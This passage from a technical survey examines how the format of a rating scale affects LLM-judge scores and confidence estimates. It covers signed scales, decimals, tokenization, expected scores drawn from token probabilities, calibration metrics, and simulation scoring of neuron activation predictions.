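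The −5 to 5 scale changed the average by less than 2 points on each of the eight benchmarks, compared with the 0 to 5 scale. Individual scores were less stable than the averages, but the number that moved by more than 10 points was only slightly higher than with the 0 to 10 scale. Some of that movement is probably variation between runs.

The choice of reference may understate the effect on averages. A fairer comparison for −5 to 5 is the 0 to 10 scale, which covers the same distance. Compared with 0 to 10, the signed scale raised the average by 4.3 points on Arena-Hard, 5.0 on WildBench and 6.9 on WritingBench, the three benchmarks of open-ended requests and writing. The change was under 2 points on the other five. The other three signed scales also had higher averages than 0 to 10 on all three open-ended benchmarks, even though they end at other numbers, so the judge's strong tendency to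 give 5 may not fully explain the high scores on −5 to 5.

This resembles the shift that Schwarz and colleagues found in people. A judge may be willing to give a wrong answer −5 but reluctant to give a mediocre essay a negative score. The paper doesn't include the raw scores on these scales, which would show whether that is true.

### What could explain the effect

Toxicity is the only unipolar quality in either of the two studies that tested it, so the explanation rests on a single example. Toxicity ratings are also less stable. When Jo and colleagues changed only the length of the scale, about 29% of the comments changed category, a far larger share than for the reviews or news sentences. So part of the 40% that changed with the sign may reflect the difficulty of the task. But general instability doesn't explain why so many comments moved in the same direction. Stated confidence, which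 runs from none to complete, is also unipolar, but none of these experiments put it on a signed scale.

It's also unclear why models react to the sign. They may infer from a minus sign that the quality has an opposite, as people seem to do, or they may follow the way numbers are used in their training text. Conventions already exist in software, where VADER scores sentiment from −1 to 1 and Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, scores from 0 to 1. Under either explanation, a model would often write 0 for "not toxic". Researchers could help to distinguish the two by having models rate an invented unipolar quality that has no customary scale.

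The practical advice is the same in either case. Jo and colleagues recommend unsigned scales for unipolar qualities, with the lowest number meaning that the quality is absent. A developer who already uses a signed scale can check it by having the judge rate a few dozen plainly harmless texts. If many of them score 0 instead of the minimum, the normalized scores are too high. This advice applies to ratings, not to quantities that can be negative, such as the activations of some neurons.

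## Decimals, whole numbers and percentages

After normalization, 0.85 on a 0 to 1 scale, 85 on a 0 to 100 scale and a probability of 85% are the same score. But a language model writes each with different tokens, and the requested format can change the score.

### How models write 0.85

Tokenizers, the programs that convert text into tokens, split numbers differently. Llama 3.1's tokenizer keeps up to three digits together, while Qwen3's makes every digit a separate token.

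| Number | Tokens in Llama 3.1 | Tokens in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | `0` `.` `85` | `0` `.` `8` `5` |
| 85 | `85` | `8` `5` |
| 85% | `85` `%` | `8` `5` `%` |
| 100 | `100` | `1` `0` `0` |

Models write from left to right, so the first token limits what can follow. On a 0 to 100 scale in whole numbers, Llama 3.1 writes the whole score as one token. Qwen3 writes one digit per token, so if it starts with 8, it can only give 8 or a score from 80 to 89. If it starts with 1, it can still give 1, 10 to 19, or 100. On a 0 to 1 scale, both models start with 1 for the top score and 0 for any other score.

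This can change the score when the program always takes the most likely token. Suppose a model gives a probability of 35% to full marks, 25% to a score of 95, 20% to 90 and 20% to 85, whatever the format:

| Tokenizer and scale | Most likely first token | Score written |
|---|---|---:|
| Llama 3.1, 0 to 100 | `100` (35%) | 100 |
| Qwen3, 0 to 100 | `9` (45%) | 95 |
| Either, 0 to 1 | `0` (65%) | 0.95 |

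On the 0 to 1 scale, such a model writes 1 only if full marks are more likely than all other scores combined. The effect disappears at a temperature of 1, because the model then gives each score in proportion to its probability. The effect may also be weaker in judges that reason before they answer, since they may have already chosen a number and only need to repeat it.

A model can also write the same decimal score in more than one way, such as 0.9 or 0.90, which splits the score's probability between the two spellings. This matters most for software that calculates a score from token probabilities. The percent sign comes after the digits, so it can't affect them, but the prompt's request for a percentage can.

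Starting a score with "0." could also push it up, for instance if decimals such as 0.95 are especially common in training text, but this is conjecture. A controlled test would supply the "0." in advance and compare the digits the model writes next with the numbers it gives on a scale from 0 to 100. None of the comparisons below does this.

### Confidence from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared the two scales directly. Four Llama judges chose the better of two responses and stated their confidence in the verdict. Two were ordinary models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two were J1 models, versions trained specifically for judging. The study tested each judge with and without an instruction to mention any uncertainty in its reasoning.

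The researchers measured calibration with the Kuiper statistic. To calculate it, they sort the *n* verdicts from lowest to highest confidence and keep a running total of the gaps between outcome and confidence:

$$C_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(R_j-S_j)\,S_j$$

Here *S_j* is the confidence as a fraction, and *R_j* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying by *S_j* gives more weight to confident verdicts. The statistic is the highest value of the running total minus the lowest, including the starting value of 0, and a lower figure is better. If a judge states 90% confidence in every verdict and gets 70% right, the total falls to (0.7 − 0.9) × 0.9 = −0.18, and the statistic is about 0.18.

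| Judge | Mentions uncertainty, 0–1 | Mentions uncertainty, 0–100 | No such instruction, 0–1 | No such instruction, 0–100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.143 | 0.263 | 0.203 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.262 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.171 |
| Llama 70B | 0.148 | 0.145 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The 0 to 100 scale had better calibration in six of the eight comparisons, and its average calibration error was lower by 0.028. The instruction to mention uncertainty helped by about the same amount. The whole advantage of the 0 to 100 scale came from the two small judges, which improved by an average of 0.056. For the two large judges the average difference was almost zero, and J1 Llama 70B did slightly better on the 0 to 1 scale in both of its comparisons.

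Judges in this study were generally overconfident, so the small judges' better calibration on the 0 to 100 scale could mean that they stated lower confidence on it. That would fit the idea that "0." pushes scores up, but the paper doesn't report the average confidence on each scale.

Another possible explanation is the example values in the prompts. The 0 to 1 prompt shows a confidence of 0.3, and the 0 to 100 prompt shows 30. A judge that follows the first example and writes one decimal place has only 11 values to choose from. If it would have written 95 on the 0 to 100 scale, it must now write 0.9 or 1.0, and rounding up makes an overconfident judge more overconfident.

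The comparisons with the uncertainty instruction also isolate the effect of scale less well than the others. The published 0 to 100 prompt with that instruction uses 50 as its example and asks how likely the verdict is to be correct, while the other prompts ask how confident the judge is. Radharapu and colleagues don't publish the matching 0 to 1 prompt, so the two may differ in more than the scale.

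### Fractions, percentages and scores out of ten

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) also tried percentages in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They had models answer short factual questions, then used a second prompt to get the probability that the answer was correct. In three versions of this second prompt, the models had to give a number between 0.0 and 1.0, between 0% and 100%, or between 0 and 10. Two more versions replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and the last two offered phrases such as "Highly Likely" in place of numbers.

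For each answer, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the normalized confidence across the seven prompts. It averaged 0.087. When they instead varied the prompt that asked for the answer, it averaged 0.014. They subtract these figures from 1 to get robustness scores of 0.913 and 0.986. They used greedy decoding for their robustness tests, so chance variation should be small.

It's unclear how much of the 0.087 comes from number formats, because the figure pools all seven prompts. The researchers converted the strongest phrase, "Almost Certain", to 0.95, so a model that expressed complete certainty on every prompt would still have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The published "certainty" prompt also asks for a number between 0 and 10, although its label indicates a 0 to 1 scale. If the software treated the replies as fractions, that would have added more variation.

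Comparing the prompts in pairs shows the effect of the scale more clearly. In larger models, confidence scores remained well correlated when the scale or the key word changed, and less so when phrases replaced numbers. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent. Similarly, the scale clearly mattered only for the small Llama judges. But a strong correlation doesn't show that 0.85 and 85% express the same certainty, because all the scores on one scale could be higher by the same amount.

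Another risk of the 0 to 1 scale is that a model may treat the request as a yes-or-no question, since 0 and 1 are both valid replies. In one published example, Mistral-123B gave the same answer under ten wordings of the question prompt, but stated a confidence of exactly 1 for five of them and exactly 0 for the other five. Xia and colleagues don't specify which confidence prompt they used in this example, so the scale may not be responsible.

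### Ratings from 0 to 1

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, the average rating of answers was lower on the 0 to 1 scale than on the 0 to 100 scale for five of the eight benchmarks, and higher by at most 1.6 points for the other three. These results don't support the idea that "0." pushes scores up.

| Benchmark | Average, 0–1 | Average, 0–100 | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA | 73.1 | 78.0 | −4.9 |
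| AIME | 67.4 | 71.0 | −3.6 |
| IFEval | 80.2 | 82.5 | −2.3 |
| MATH-500 | 85.7 | 87.8 | −2.1 |
| WildBench | 81.3 | 83.4 | −2.1 |
| WritingBench | 86.0 | 85.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 84.6 | 84.1 | +0.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 94.9 | 93.3 | +1.6 |

The two largest drops are on GPQA and AIME, where every answer is either correct or incorrect. The judge may have treated the 0 to 1 scale as false or true and scored wrong answers 0, while giving them a little credit on longer scales.

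The changes in individual GPQA scores fit this explanation. Switching from the 0 to 5 scale to the 0 to 1 scale moved 93 of the 448 scores by more than 10 points, but only 13 by more than 20. A wrong answer that gets 1 out of 5 on the first scale and 0 on the second moves by exactly 20 points, so it would be one of the 80 in between. If all 80 lost 20 points this way, the average would fall by 3.6 points, and it actually fell by 4.4. Switching from the 0 to 5 scale to the 0 to 100 scale, where the judge can give a wrong answer 10 or 15, moved only 34 scores by more than 10 points. The raw scores on the 0 to 1 scale would show whether the explanation is right, but the paper doesn't include them.

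The prompt didn't mention decimals. A judge might give partial credit more often if told it can write scores such as 0.15. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used longer prompts that illustrated the 0 to 1 scale with two decimal places, and found nearly the same error on that scale as on 0 to 100.

### Whole numbers and free decimals

To isolate the effect of decimals, Jo and colleagues compared each of their eight whole-number scales with a version that had the same limits but allowed decimals. Scores changed by 0.098 on average, and 19.2% of texts changed category. The average change was 0.146 on three-point scales and 0.078 on 21-point scales.

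Some of this movement is simple rounding. A judgement of 0.60, for example, becomes 0.50 on a three-point scale in whole numbers.

A scale with *k* points has normalized gaps of 1/(*k* − 1). Rounding moves a score by at most half a gap. If the scores are spread evenly, it moves them by a quarter of a gap on average:

$$\text{average movement from rounding}=\frac{1}{4(k-1)}$$

Rounding can also move a score into a different category. A score of 0.30 belongs to the lowest third, but on a three-point scale it rounds to 0.50, which is in the middle third. The same happens to every score between 0.25 and 0.33, and scores between 0.67 and 0.75 move from the highest third to the middle. Together, these scores make up a sixth of the range. The table shows the same calculation for each scale length.

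| Points | Average movement | Largest movement | Texts that change category |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 8.3% |
| 11 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 3.3% |
| 21 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 1.7% |

On three-point scales, rounding could therefore account for most of the movement of 0.146. It could also account for most of the category changes, since 18.2% to 20.1% of texts changed category at every scale length. On 21-point scales, rounding explains little of the movement or the category changes.

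The averages are only a guide because the scores weren't spread evenly. Most film reviews scored near one end of the scale, many news sentences scored in the middle, and models often wrote whole numbers even when they could use decimals. But however the scores are spread, rounding to a 21-point scale can't move any of them by more than 0.025, so at least 0.053 of the 0.078 must have another cause.

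One possible explanation is ordinary variation between runs. The sampling settings allowed it, and the researchers do not report repeating the scoring on the same scale. Their confidence interval for the 21-point result is very narrow, from 0.077 to 0.078, but they calculated it by resampling the texts, so it shows how much the average would vary with different texts, not between runs.

Variation between runs could be large enough to matter. If it matched the level measured for the German benchmark MÖVE, which used other judges and tasks, two runs would differ by roughly 0.05 to 0.06 on average, which is close to the unexplained movement. The results from Jo and colleagues are consistent with noise of this size. When they changed only the length of a scale with decimals, which requires no rounding, scores moved by 0.068, and that figure includes any variation between runs.

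The wording of the prompts could also have contributed. Every prompt described the low end, middle and high end of the scale, but the longer whole-number scales also had labels for levels in between. For example, the labels on the 21-point scale for political leaning distinguished slight, moderate, strong and far left. The two formats are easier to compare on three-point scales, which have no levels in between, but rounding also has its largest effect on those scales.

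This experiment therefore shows that decimal and whole-number scores aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that allowing decimals changes a model's judgement. Scoring each text twice on the same scale would show how much of the change in scores is noise. Using the same labels in both formats would rule out differences in the labels as a cause.

### When the prompt shows an example number

A prompt can determine how many decimals a model writes without mentioning decimals. The sample reply in the activation prompt used by van der Ben and colleagues ("3.5, 0.0, 8.2, 1.0") suggests one decimal place. A model that follows it has 101 possible values from 0 to 10 instead of the 11 whole numbers. An example such as 0.83 would similarly suggest two decimal places on a 0 to 1 scale. The limits of the scale can also be a hint. Xia and colleagues wrote them as "0.0 and 1.0" in one prompt, which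 suggests 11 possible values, and as "0% and 100%" in another, which suggests 101.

An example in a prompt may influence which number the judge gives as well as its format. A judge shown "30" might write 30 more often, or might state lower confidence in general. If the judge is overconfident, lower confidence would improve its calibration without making it better at telling which verdicts are right. The four confidence prompts that Radharapu and colleagues published can't show whether this happened, because the example changes from 30 to 50 only between prompts that also differ in other wording.

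To test for copying, a developer could run the same prompt with 30, 50 and then 80 as the example, and compare both the average score and the share of replies that match the example. The simplest way to avoid copying is to state the permitted precision and leave out the example. Jo and colleagues put a description of the required number in their output format instead of a sample value. One of Radharapu and colleagues' prompts for scores from 0 to 10 permits "either an integer or a decimal with up to 0.1 precision".

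Examples can also contradict the scale. Another of their prompts asks for confidence from 0 to 100, but its sample output ends with "Confidence: 0.85". A model that copies this format would appear to be less than 1% confident unless the software detects the mistake. Such misreadings can't have been common in this study. GPT-OSS-20B, the judge given this type of prompt, was right 92.3% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench and had an expected calibration error of only 0.019. If even 5% of its replies had been read as less than 1% confident, the error would have been more than twice as large.

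The software can't always correct a mistake like this, because a reply of 1 could mean either 1% or complete certainty. Dividing every number above 1 by 100 handles 85 and 0.85 correctly, but a reply of 1 that was meant as 1% is still read as certainty. It's safer to reject replies in the wrong format and count them.

### What extra decimals add

Additional decimals are useful only if the judge can distinguish texts that finely. Suppose its scores for the same text vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, about the level in MÖVE. Rounding to steps of size *d* adds an error with a standard deviation of about *d*/√12. If the two errors are independent, the total is

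$$\sqrt{0.05^2+\frac{d^2}{12}}$$

| Step size | Total standard deviation | Increase due to rounding |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.052 | 4% |
| 0.10 | 0.058 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 0.088 | 76% |

For such a judge, a third decimal place would be pointless, and even the second adds little beyond steps of 0.05. Going from five points to 11 helps much more. The film reviews scored by Jo and colleagues also suggest that extra precision soon stops helping. Whole-number scales with three points had the lowest rank correlation with human ratings, between 0.87 and 0.90, but no scale exceeded 0.95.

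Models' preference for round numbers limits the gain further, because they leave most of the extra values unused.

More decimals reduce ties, but breaking a tie helps only when the extra digits carry information. If a judge can't tell two answers apart and randomly gives one 0.83 and the other 0.84, the better answer ranks first half the time. AUROC already counts a tie as half a correct ranking, so breaking ties at random leaves it unchanged on average.

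## Reading the score from token probabilities

Software doesn't have to use the number a model writes. When a judge writes 8, it has also computed a probability for 7, 9 and every other token at that position. These probabilities carry information that the written score leaves out, such as whether the judge was closer to a 7 or a 9. The expected score uses them by averaging the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

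$$\text{expected score}=\sum_k k\,p(k)$$

Suppose a judge rates two answers:

| | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 9 | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First answer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8 | 8.1 |
| Second answer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | 7.7 |

At a temperature of zero, the answers receive the same written score, but the first has a higher expected score. Researchers also calculate expected values from token probabilities when models predict feature activations.

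### G-Eval and later tests

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) brought the method into use for judges. The researchers had noticed that one score, such as 3 out of 5, often dominated a judge's ratings, and that judges usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, using the expected score raised the rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, fell from 0.446 to 0.418 for GPT-4, but the researchers say that ties inflate this measure for written scores.

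GPT-4 didn't provide token probabilities at the time, so G-Eval sampled 20 scores per summary and used the share of each score as its probability. These estimates are less exact than the real probabilities. With 20 samples each, the two answers in the example above would tie or come out in the wrong order about 4% of the time.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the idea more broadly. Four judges had to identify the response that people preferred in each pair, and the expected score was more accurate than the written score in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the results on the RewardBench benchmark when the judges scored each response separately without explanation. A tie counts as half right.

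| Judge | Scale | Accuracy, written score | Accuracy, expected score | Pairs with tied written scores |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 1–9 | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 1–99 | 81.7% | 86.7% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1–9 | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1–99 | 72.0% | 79.3% | 24% |

When the written scores tied, the expected score picked the better response 69% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random tie-breaking. The token probabilities therefore contained information about which response was better. A scale with eleven times as many points didn't make the written scores more accurate, and GPT-4o produced slightly more ties on it.

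The choice of scale still matters when using expected scores. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested six small judges on five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100. Expected scores usually matched human rankings better than written scores did, but each scale was best for at least one of the 30 combinations of judge and dataset. In a separate test with 24 combinations, expected scores had an average rank correlation with human judgments of 0.149 on a 1–5 scale and 0.181 on a 1–10 scale. Using separate validation data to choose a scale for each combination raised the average only to 0.187.

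### When "10" starts with "1"

The calculation is simple if every score is a single token. Some tokenizers split 10 into "1" and "0", so the first token can't distinguish a 1 from a 10, or from a 100 on a 0 to 100 scale. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 60% to 10, 30% to 9 and 10% to 8. The expected score is 9.5. A program that reads only the first token would assign the 60% to a score of 1 and calculate 4.1.

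To separate these scores, the program has to supply the "1", run the model again and read the probabilities of the next token. A scale with only single digits, such as 1 to 9, avoids the problem. Replacing the digits with letters also avoids it. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) had the judge answer A, B, C, D or E and converted the letters to scores from 1 to 5.

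Some of the probability also goes to tokens that aren't valid scores, such as the first word of an explanation. If a judge gives 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted sum is only 4.0, because half of the probability is elsewhere. Dividing by the total probability of the allowed scores corrects this:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{\sum_k k\,p(k)}{\sum_k p(k)}=\frac{4.0}{0.5}=8.0$$

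Liu, James and colleagues renormalize in this way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does the same for yes-or-no verdicts, after adding the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict. Adding them matters for numbers too, since a tokenizer may have separate tokens for "8" with and without a space in front.

If the score tokens have a low total probability, the judge may not have been about to give a score. When the format doesn't already show where the score is, Wang and colleagues look for the last position where score tokens have more than half of the probability. If they find no valid position, they record the lowest score. This treats a formatting failure as a bad rating, so it would be safer to exclude such replies and count them separately.

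Many commercial services also limit access to these probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* mentions a service that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. This is usually enough for a nine-point scale but can't cover every value from 0 to 100. Other services return no probabilities, so repeated sampling is the only way to estimate them.

### Reasoning before the score

An expected score adds little if the model already puts nearly all its probability on one number. This often happens when the model explains its rating before giving it, because the score then depends on the explanation.

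Wang and colleagues measured how widely the probability was spread over the nine scores. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points without an explanation to 0.3 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.5. When the judges gave scores, leaving out the explanation made the expected score more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. When they only named the better response, explanations usually helped, especially for the smaller judges. The experiments used short explanations and one prompt for each type of task, so longer reasoning could have a different effect.

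The score probabilities after an explanation also describe only that explanation. *G-VEval* (2024), which applies the method to captions for images and videos, gives the full calculation, in which *R* stands for a possible explanation:

$$p(k)=\sum_R p(k\mid R)\,p(R)$$

If half of a judge's possible explanations lead to a 9 and the other half to a 6, its expected score is 7.5. But once the judge has written an explanation, nearly all the token probability will be on either 9 or 6. A single explanation gives an accurate expected score only if other explanations would lead to nearly the same score. Otherwise, the program has to sample several explanations and average the scores. G-Eval largely avoids this problem because its evaluation steps are part of the prompt and the judge writes only the score.

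When models give a score without any explanation, they can put nearly all the probability on one number. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* spread the probabilities much more evenly by raising the temperature to 10 before calculating the expected score. This could help with ranking, but it changes the level of the scores. Suppose a judge scoring from 1 to 5 gives 5 a probability of 99.96% and each of the other scores 0.01%. At a temperature of 10, its expected score drops from almost 5 to about 3.5, so a cut-off chosen for unadjusted scores would no longer work.

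### Eight confidence values

The same approach can make stated confidence less coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had models label texts and state their confidence from 0 to 100. When labelling the 872 film review excerpts in SST-2 as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its replies were 95.

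With so few values, a small change in the cut-off can greatly change how many labels are rejected. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next possible cut-off reached the 98% target but rejected 39.7% of the labels.

Having so few values also makes confidence methods harder to compare. Researchers can plot the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected and use the area under this accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) to measure quality. When the curve has only a few points, researchers have to decide how to connect them. They can use straight lines, which assume that accuracy rises steadily from one point to the next, or steps, which keep accuracy constant until the next real cut-off.

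In an extreme case, a model states 95% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to reject, so the area under the curve should be 0.70. A stepped line gives this area, but a straight line gives 0.85 because, by convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when no answers remain.

The choice almost completely reversed the order of the five existing methods. The figures below are averages for Qwen3-32B over SST-2 and three other classification datasets. The last row shows the new method.

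| Source of the confidence score | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps | AUROC | ECE | Relative cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement among four sampled labels | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence for the two best labels | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
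| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence with weighted digits | – | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |

The new method calculates an expected value for each digit of the stated confidence:

$$\text{confidence}=10\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,p(\text{tens}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,p(\text{units}=d)$$

If the model writes 95, it might have given the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the second a 90% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 0. The weighted confidence is then 88 + 4.5 = 92.5.

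On SST-2, this increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630, and the model could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of its labels instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the four datasets, the AUARC rose by 0.023, which about matched the result of averaging four stated confidences but took a quarter of the computation.

However, the stepped curve probably exaggerates the benefit, because it rewards any method that breaks ties. Suppose a model gives low confidence to 30% of its answers, half of them right, and high confidence to the rest, 90% of them right. Its AUARC is 0.864. Breaking the ties with tiny random numbers, which contain no information, would raise this to about 0.880. AUROC doesn't have this problem if ties count as half, and it rose by only 0.009. By that measure, asking for the two best labels worked better than weighting the digits.

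The formula also takes the second digit's probabilities only from the case where the first digit is the one actually written, so in the example it assumes that 8 would be followed by the same digits as 9. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this as an approximation because the first digit matters most. A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't account for a third digit. If a model gives 95 a probability of 70% and 100 a probability of 30%, the expected confidence is 96.5, but the formula counts the 1 in 100 as ten and gives 71.

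A scale from 0 to 9 would remove both problems. When Merdjanovska and colleagues tried this scale with ordinary stated confidence, the stepped AUARC was 0.716, almost the same as on the 0 to 100 scale. They didn't report digit weighting on the 0 to 9 scale. They also tested the weighting on only one model, because they had no token probabilities for the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Reasoning made token probabilities less informative here too. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, the AUROC of its label probabilities fell from 0.623 to 0.529, barely above chance. The AUROC of its stated confidence stayed at 0.66.

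### The same answer in different contexts

The token probability of a label measures how likely the model was to give that answer, and it can be read without asking the model for a confidence score. It is different from the expected value of a stated number. Researchers often compare this token confidence with stated confidence to see which is better.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) show that the result depends heavily on the text before the answer. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label the same, and read the answer's token probabilities in different contexts. These included the bare question and the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability.

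The score for an answer with several tokens was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

| Average over 20 combinations | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC, token confidence | 0.568 | 0.757 |
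| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| ECE, token confidence | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.433 |

Stated confidence separates correct from incorrect answers better than token confidence in the first column, but worse in the second. The average calibration error is nearly the same in both contexts, but token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt.

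Changing the context shifted the difference in ECE between the two methods by an average of 0.287 per combination, almost as much as the average difference itself (0.304). For AUROC, the shift was 0.189, larger than the difference of 0.145. On each measure, the better method changed in eight combinations, counting only those with clear statistical evidence in both contexts. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

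Telling the model to give only a short guess nearly eliminated the average difference in AUROC between the methods, even though the prompt still didn't mention confidence. After a bare question, the model may be more likely to begin a full sentence, which would give a one-word answer a low probability even if the model could identify it as correct.

Scoring the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, as some researchers do, lowered average token confidence from 0.732 to 0.273 after the original prompt. Using only the first token of an answer changed the difference in ECE by 0.05 to 0.06. A stricter rule for counting answers as correct changed it by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original prompt.

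The original prompt asked for a probability from 0.0 to 1.0. When Kim and Kang asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 instead, the shift was 0.274 for ECE and 0.210 for AUROC, and token confidence again separated answers better after the confidence prompt in all 20 combinations. The decimal format therefore didn't cause the effect. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3-8B, because they excluded about three-quarters of its replies for lacking a required label. The check also doesn't show whether the models stated the same confidence on both scales.

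A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the chat format presents the answer as the model's own or the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared identical answers presented both ways. Presenting them as the model's own raised the percentages it stated by an average of 18 points. It also raised the probability of the token "true" by 16 points when the model judged whether the answer was correct, so reading confidence from token probabilities does not avoid this bias.

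### Distortions that remain

Expected scores remove most ties and much of the rounding on short scales. They also make the result less dependent on which score is most likely. Wang and colleagues changed the scale from 1–9 to 1–99 for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on a second benchmark, MT-Bench. When the judges gave no explanation, the accuracy of the expected score changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, compared with up to 3.2 points for the written score. With explanations, the largest changes were 1.2 points for the expected score and 2.4 for the written score. Accuracy here measures how well the judges ordered the responses, so these figures don't show that the normalized scores stayed at the same level.

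The preference for round numbers also appears in the token probabilities. On the 1 to 99 scale, GPT-4o gave multiples of five an average probability of 0.036 each, but gave the numbers next to them only 0.002 each. The final scores look smooth because an average of round numbers can fall between them. However, the scores still depend mainly on how the model divides its probability among a few round numbers.

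Averaging also can't correct a misunderstanding of the scale. Suppose a judge scores a harmless comment on a −5 to +5 scale and puts 90% probability on 0 and 10% on −5. The expected score is −0.5, which normalizes to 0.45, still in the middle category. If a judge puts most of its probability on 7.0 on a scale ending at 7.2, the expected score will stay close to 7.0. Averaging doesn't fix poor calibration either. Weighting the digits of Qwen3-32B's confidence by their probabilities changed its ECE only from 0.235 to 0.234.

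Expected scores add a distortion near the ends of a scale. If a judge gives 5 a probability of 70% and 4 a probability of 30% on a 1 to 5 scale, its written score normalizes to 1.00 and its expected score to 0.925. The expected score can reach the maximum only if the judge gives every lower score a probability of zero. A developer who switches to expected scores therefore needs to choose the cut-off again, even if the judge, the prompt and the scale stay the same.

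## Predicting how strongly an internal feature fires

Software can record a feature's activation while a model runs, so researchers can compare each predicted activation with the real one. Toxicity ratings can't be checked this way because they have no exact true value. The measure researchers usually use for activation predictions penalizes some errors of scale heavily and others not at all.

A neuron is a unit in a language model's hidden layers. The model computes an activation for it at every token of a text, and the neuron fires when that activation is high. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also study sparse-autoencoder features, which ideally respond to one thing each and can be tested in the same way.

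### From activations to a simulation score

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI designed the test for neurons. It has five steps.

1. Software runs the model under study on a large collection of text and records the neuron's activation at every token.
2. It selects texts on which the neuron fires strongly, sets negative activations to zero, and rescales the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 for the strongest.
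3. An explainer model reads these texts with a number beside each token and writes a short explanation, such as "references to Canada".
4. A simulator model reads the explanation and some new texts, and predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each token.
5. The software calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens together. This is the simulation score.

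For an imaginary neuron whose strongest activation is 6.0, the second step works like this:

| Token | Real activation | Number in the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| She | −0.1 | 0 |
| left | 0.2 | 0 |
| snowy | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ottawa | 3.1 | 5 |
| Canada | 6.0 | 10 |

Only the numbers in the prompts change. The final correlation uses the real activations, including negative ones.

In the original method, the prompt lists the tokens with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. At each "unknown", the program reads the probability that the simulator would have written each number from 0 to 10, and takes the expected value as the prediction. The simulator doesn't write any predictions itself, and one pass through the model covers the whole text.

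A program can read predicted activations from a model's most likely tokens only if those tokens include a number at each position. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, first read the 20 most likely tokens from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In 21 of 100 trial texts, at least one position had no number among them, which made the whole text unusable. Reading the top 100 tokens reduced the failures to 88 of 11,590 texts. If the tokenizer splits 10 into two tokens, the program can also misread the strongest activation, 10, as 1.

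For services that return no token probabilities, another version of the software has the simulator write out its numbers. The software replaces any number outside the range with 0, so an 11 becomes a prediction of no activity. If the reply covers the wrong number of tokens, the software sets every prediction for that text to 0.

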